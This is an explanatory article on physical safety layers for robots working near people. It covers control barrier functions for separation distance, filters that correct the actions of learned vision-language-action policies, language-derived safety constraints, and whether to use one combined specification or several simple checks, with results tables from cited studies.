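This simple version assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. If the worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s from 1.0 m away, the inequality requires v ≤ −0.6, so the arm must back away at 0.6 m/s or faster. If it was driving forward at 1.0 m/s, it would need almost half a second to reverse.

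Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, allow for braking by replacing d with the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began stopping now. They assume a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 0.25 m. If the robot moves at 1.0 m/s towards a person who walks steadily towards it at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1.23 m before the robot stops. Their h is therefore positive only if the two are more than 1.48 m apart.

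They compared three controllers on a simulated industrial arm that moved objects for 15,000 seconds near a recorded person.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit on a fixed path | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% |
| Barrier function, with adjustable speed and a limit on leaving the path | 789 | 93% |

The standard controller kept stopping because it assumed a person would always walk towards the robot at constant speed, while the barrier functions used the person's measured motion. The second controller completed the most laps, but its evasive movements took it into the operator's workspace.

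In a test on the real arm, h sometimes became negative when the person moved quickly towards the robot. At some of those moments the robot was still moving towards the person, because it could not reverse immediately. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) explains that the controller can satisfy the inequality only if the robot has enough acceleration available, and that a person who accelerates towards the robot can make a violation unavoidable. A heavy load reduces the available acceleration, so a barrier function also depends on the weight condition.

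### Constraint layers on learned policies

A barrier function can also correct the output of a neural network that moves the robot directly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *VLSA* with a system called AEGIS, without retraining the network. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and other software locates it with cameras. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids, and a solver finds the safe command closest to the network's output. The correction takes about 0.36 ms per step.

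Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated episodes with household objects in the way. The table gives results for the arm with its full range of movement.

| Measure | Network alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks completed | 54.3% | 46.3% |

AEGIS has a proof that the hand cannot hit the obstacle, yet 31% of the episodes included a collision. The proof assumes that the system has found the right obstacle and enclosed all of it, and it covers only the hand, not the rest of the arm. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors in perception. They also found that avoiding an obstacle could move the arm into positions rare in the network's training data, from which it failed to finish the task. That may explain the result on long tasks.

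Later systems improve on AEGIS on the same benchmark. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the constraint while the network is generating its actions. The method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) guides the arm back towards its task after an evasive movement, which improved collision avoidance and task success.

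Another kind of filter gets its limits from spoken or written instructions. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use GPT-4o to turn a request such as "move slowly near the sofa" into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, and limits on driving and turning speed. A separate program simulates many possible movements and changes the robot's command if the planned one would break a limit.

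GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and returned a request for clarification in the other eight. In simulation, the robot obeyed the instructions in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of rule. With a filter that accounted only for physical obstacles, it did so in 0% to 80% of runs. The simulated sensors were perfect, and Feng and colleagues give no formal guarantee that a safe movement will always be available.

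The form resembles a contract between the language model and the filter. It is short enough for a person to review, but has no field for force or deadlines. Feng and colleagues leave force limits to future work on robots that handle objects. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) applies a language-based filter to robot arms, though not to limit force. The filter usually guided the arm to the block that the instruction required, but the arm completed the whole stack much less often.

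### One rich specification or several simple ones

The best argument for a single specification is that it leaves fewer places where layers can conflict. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation*, Zhaoyuan Gu's doctoral thesis, gives an example of work divided between layers. Gu's first planner used LTL to choose recovery steps and had to return Cassie, a two-legged robot, to steady walking within two steps of a push. A separate optimiser removed the steps that Cassie's body could not perform, and another program handled pushes that came mid-step.

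Gu's second planner chooses the steps, their timing and the motion together in one optimisation, 50 times a second. It maximises the robustness of an STL formula, a margin that the LTL planner could not measure. If no motion satisfies the formula, it can still choose the motion that comes closest. In tests with 432 simulated pushes of 80 to 400 N, it withstood larger pushes than the LTL planner did. The real robot recovered from a sideways pull of 130 N and walked on the deck of a moving ship. The two planners differ in more than their logic, so STL may not account for the whole improvement.

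Even this design has a separate controller, which runs 2,000 times a second. Gu argues for keeping the planner and controller separate and passing physical quantities such as foot positions between them, so that engineers can find the source of an error. The robustness guarantees depend on a simplified robot model that leaves out some contacts and motor limits.

A single specification also makes conflicts easier to find. A designer who saw the spill limit and the separation formula side by side would notice that gentle braking requires more distance. However, a long formula is hard to review, and people often misjudge even short ones. A single checker would also have to wait for its slowest data, and one failure could stop all the checks.

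Several simple checks avoid these problems. An engineer can test a torque cap without understanding the language model, and the cap still works if the planner crashes. But simple rules can conflict during operation, so designers have to set priorities among them in advance. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) gives a robot arm separate distance limits for a person's head and hands. When the arm cannot meet both, the controller relaxes the limit for the hands first.

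Several simple checks are better for a robot that works beside people, provided they share one list of loads, braking figures and limits. A change in the maximum part weight should update the plan rule, the separation formula and the speed cap together. Engineers should also test the contracts by breaking one condition at a time. They could put a 12 kg weight in the parts bin or cover a camera, then confirm that a check responds before the arm reaches a dummy hand.
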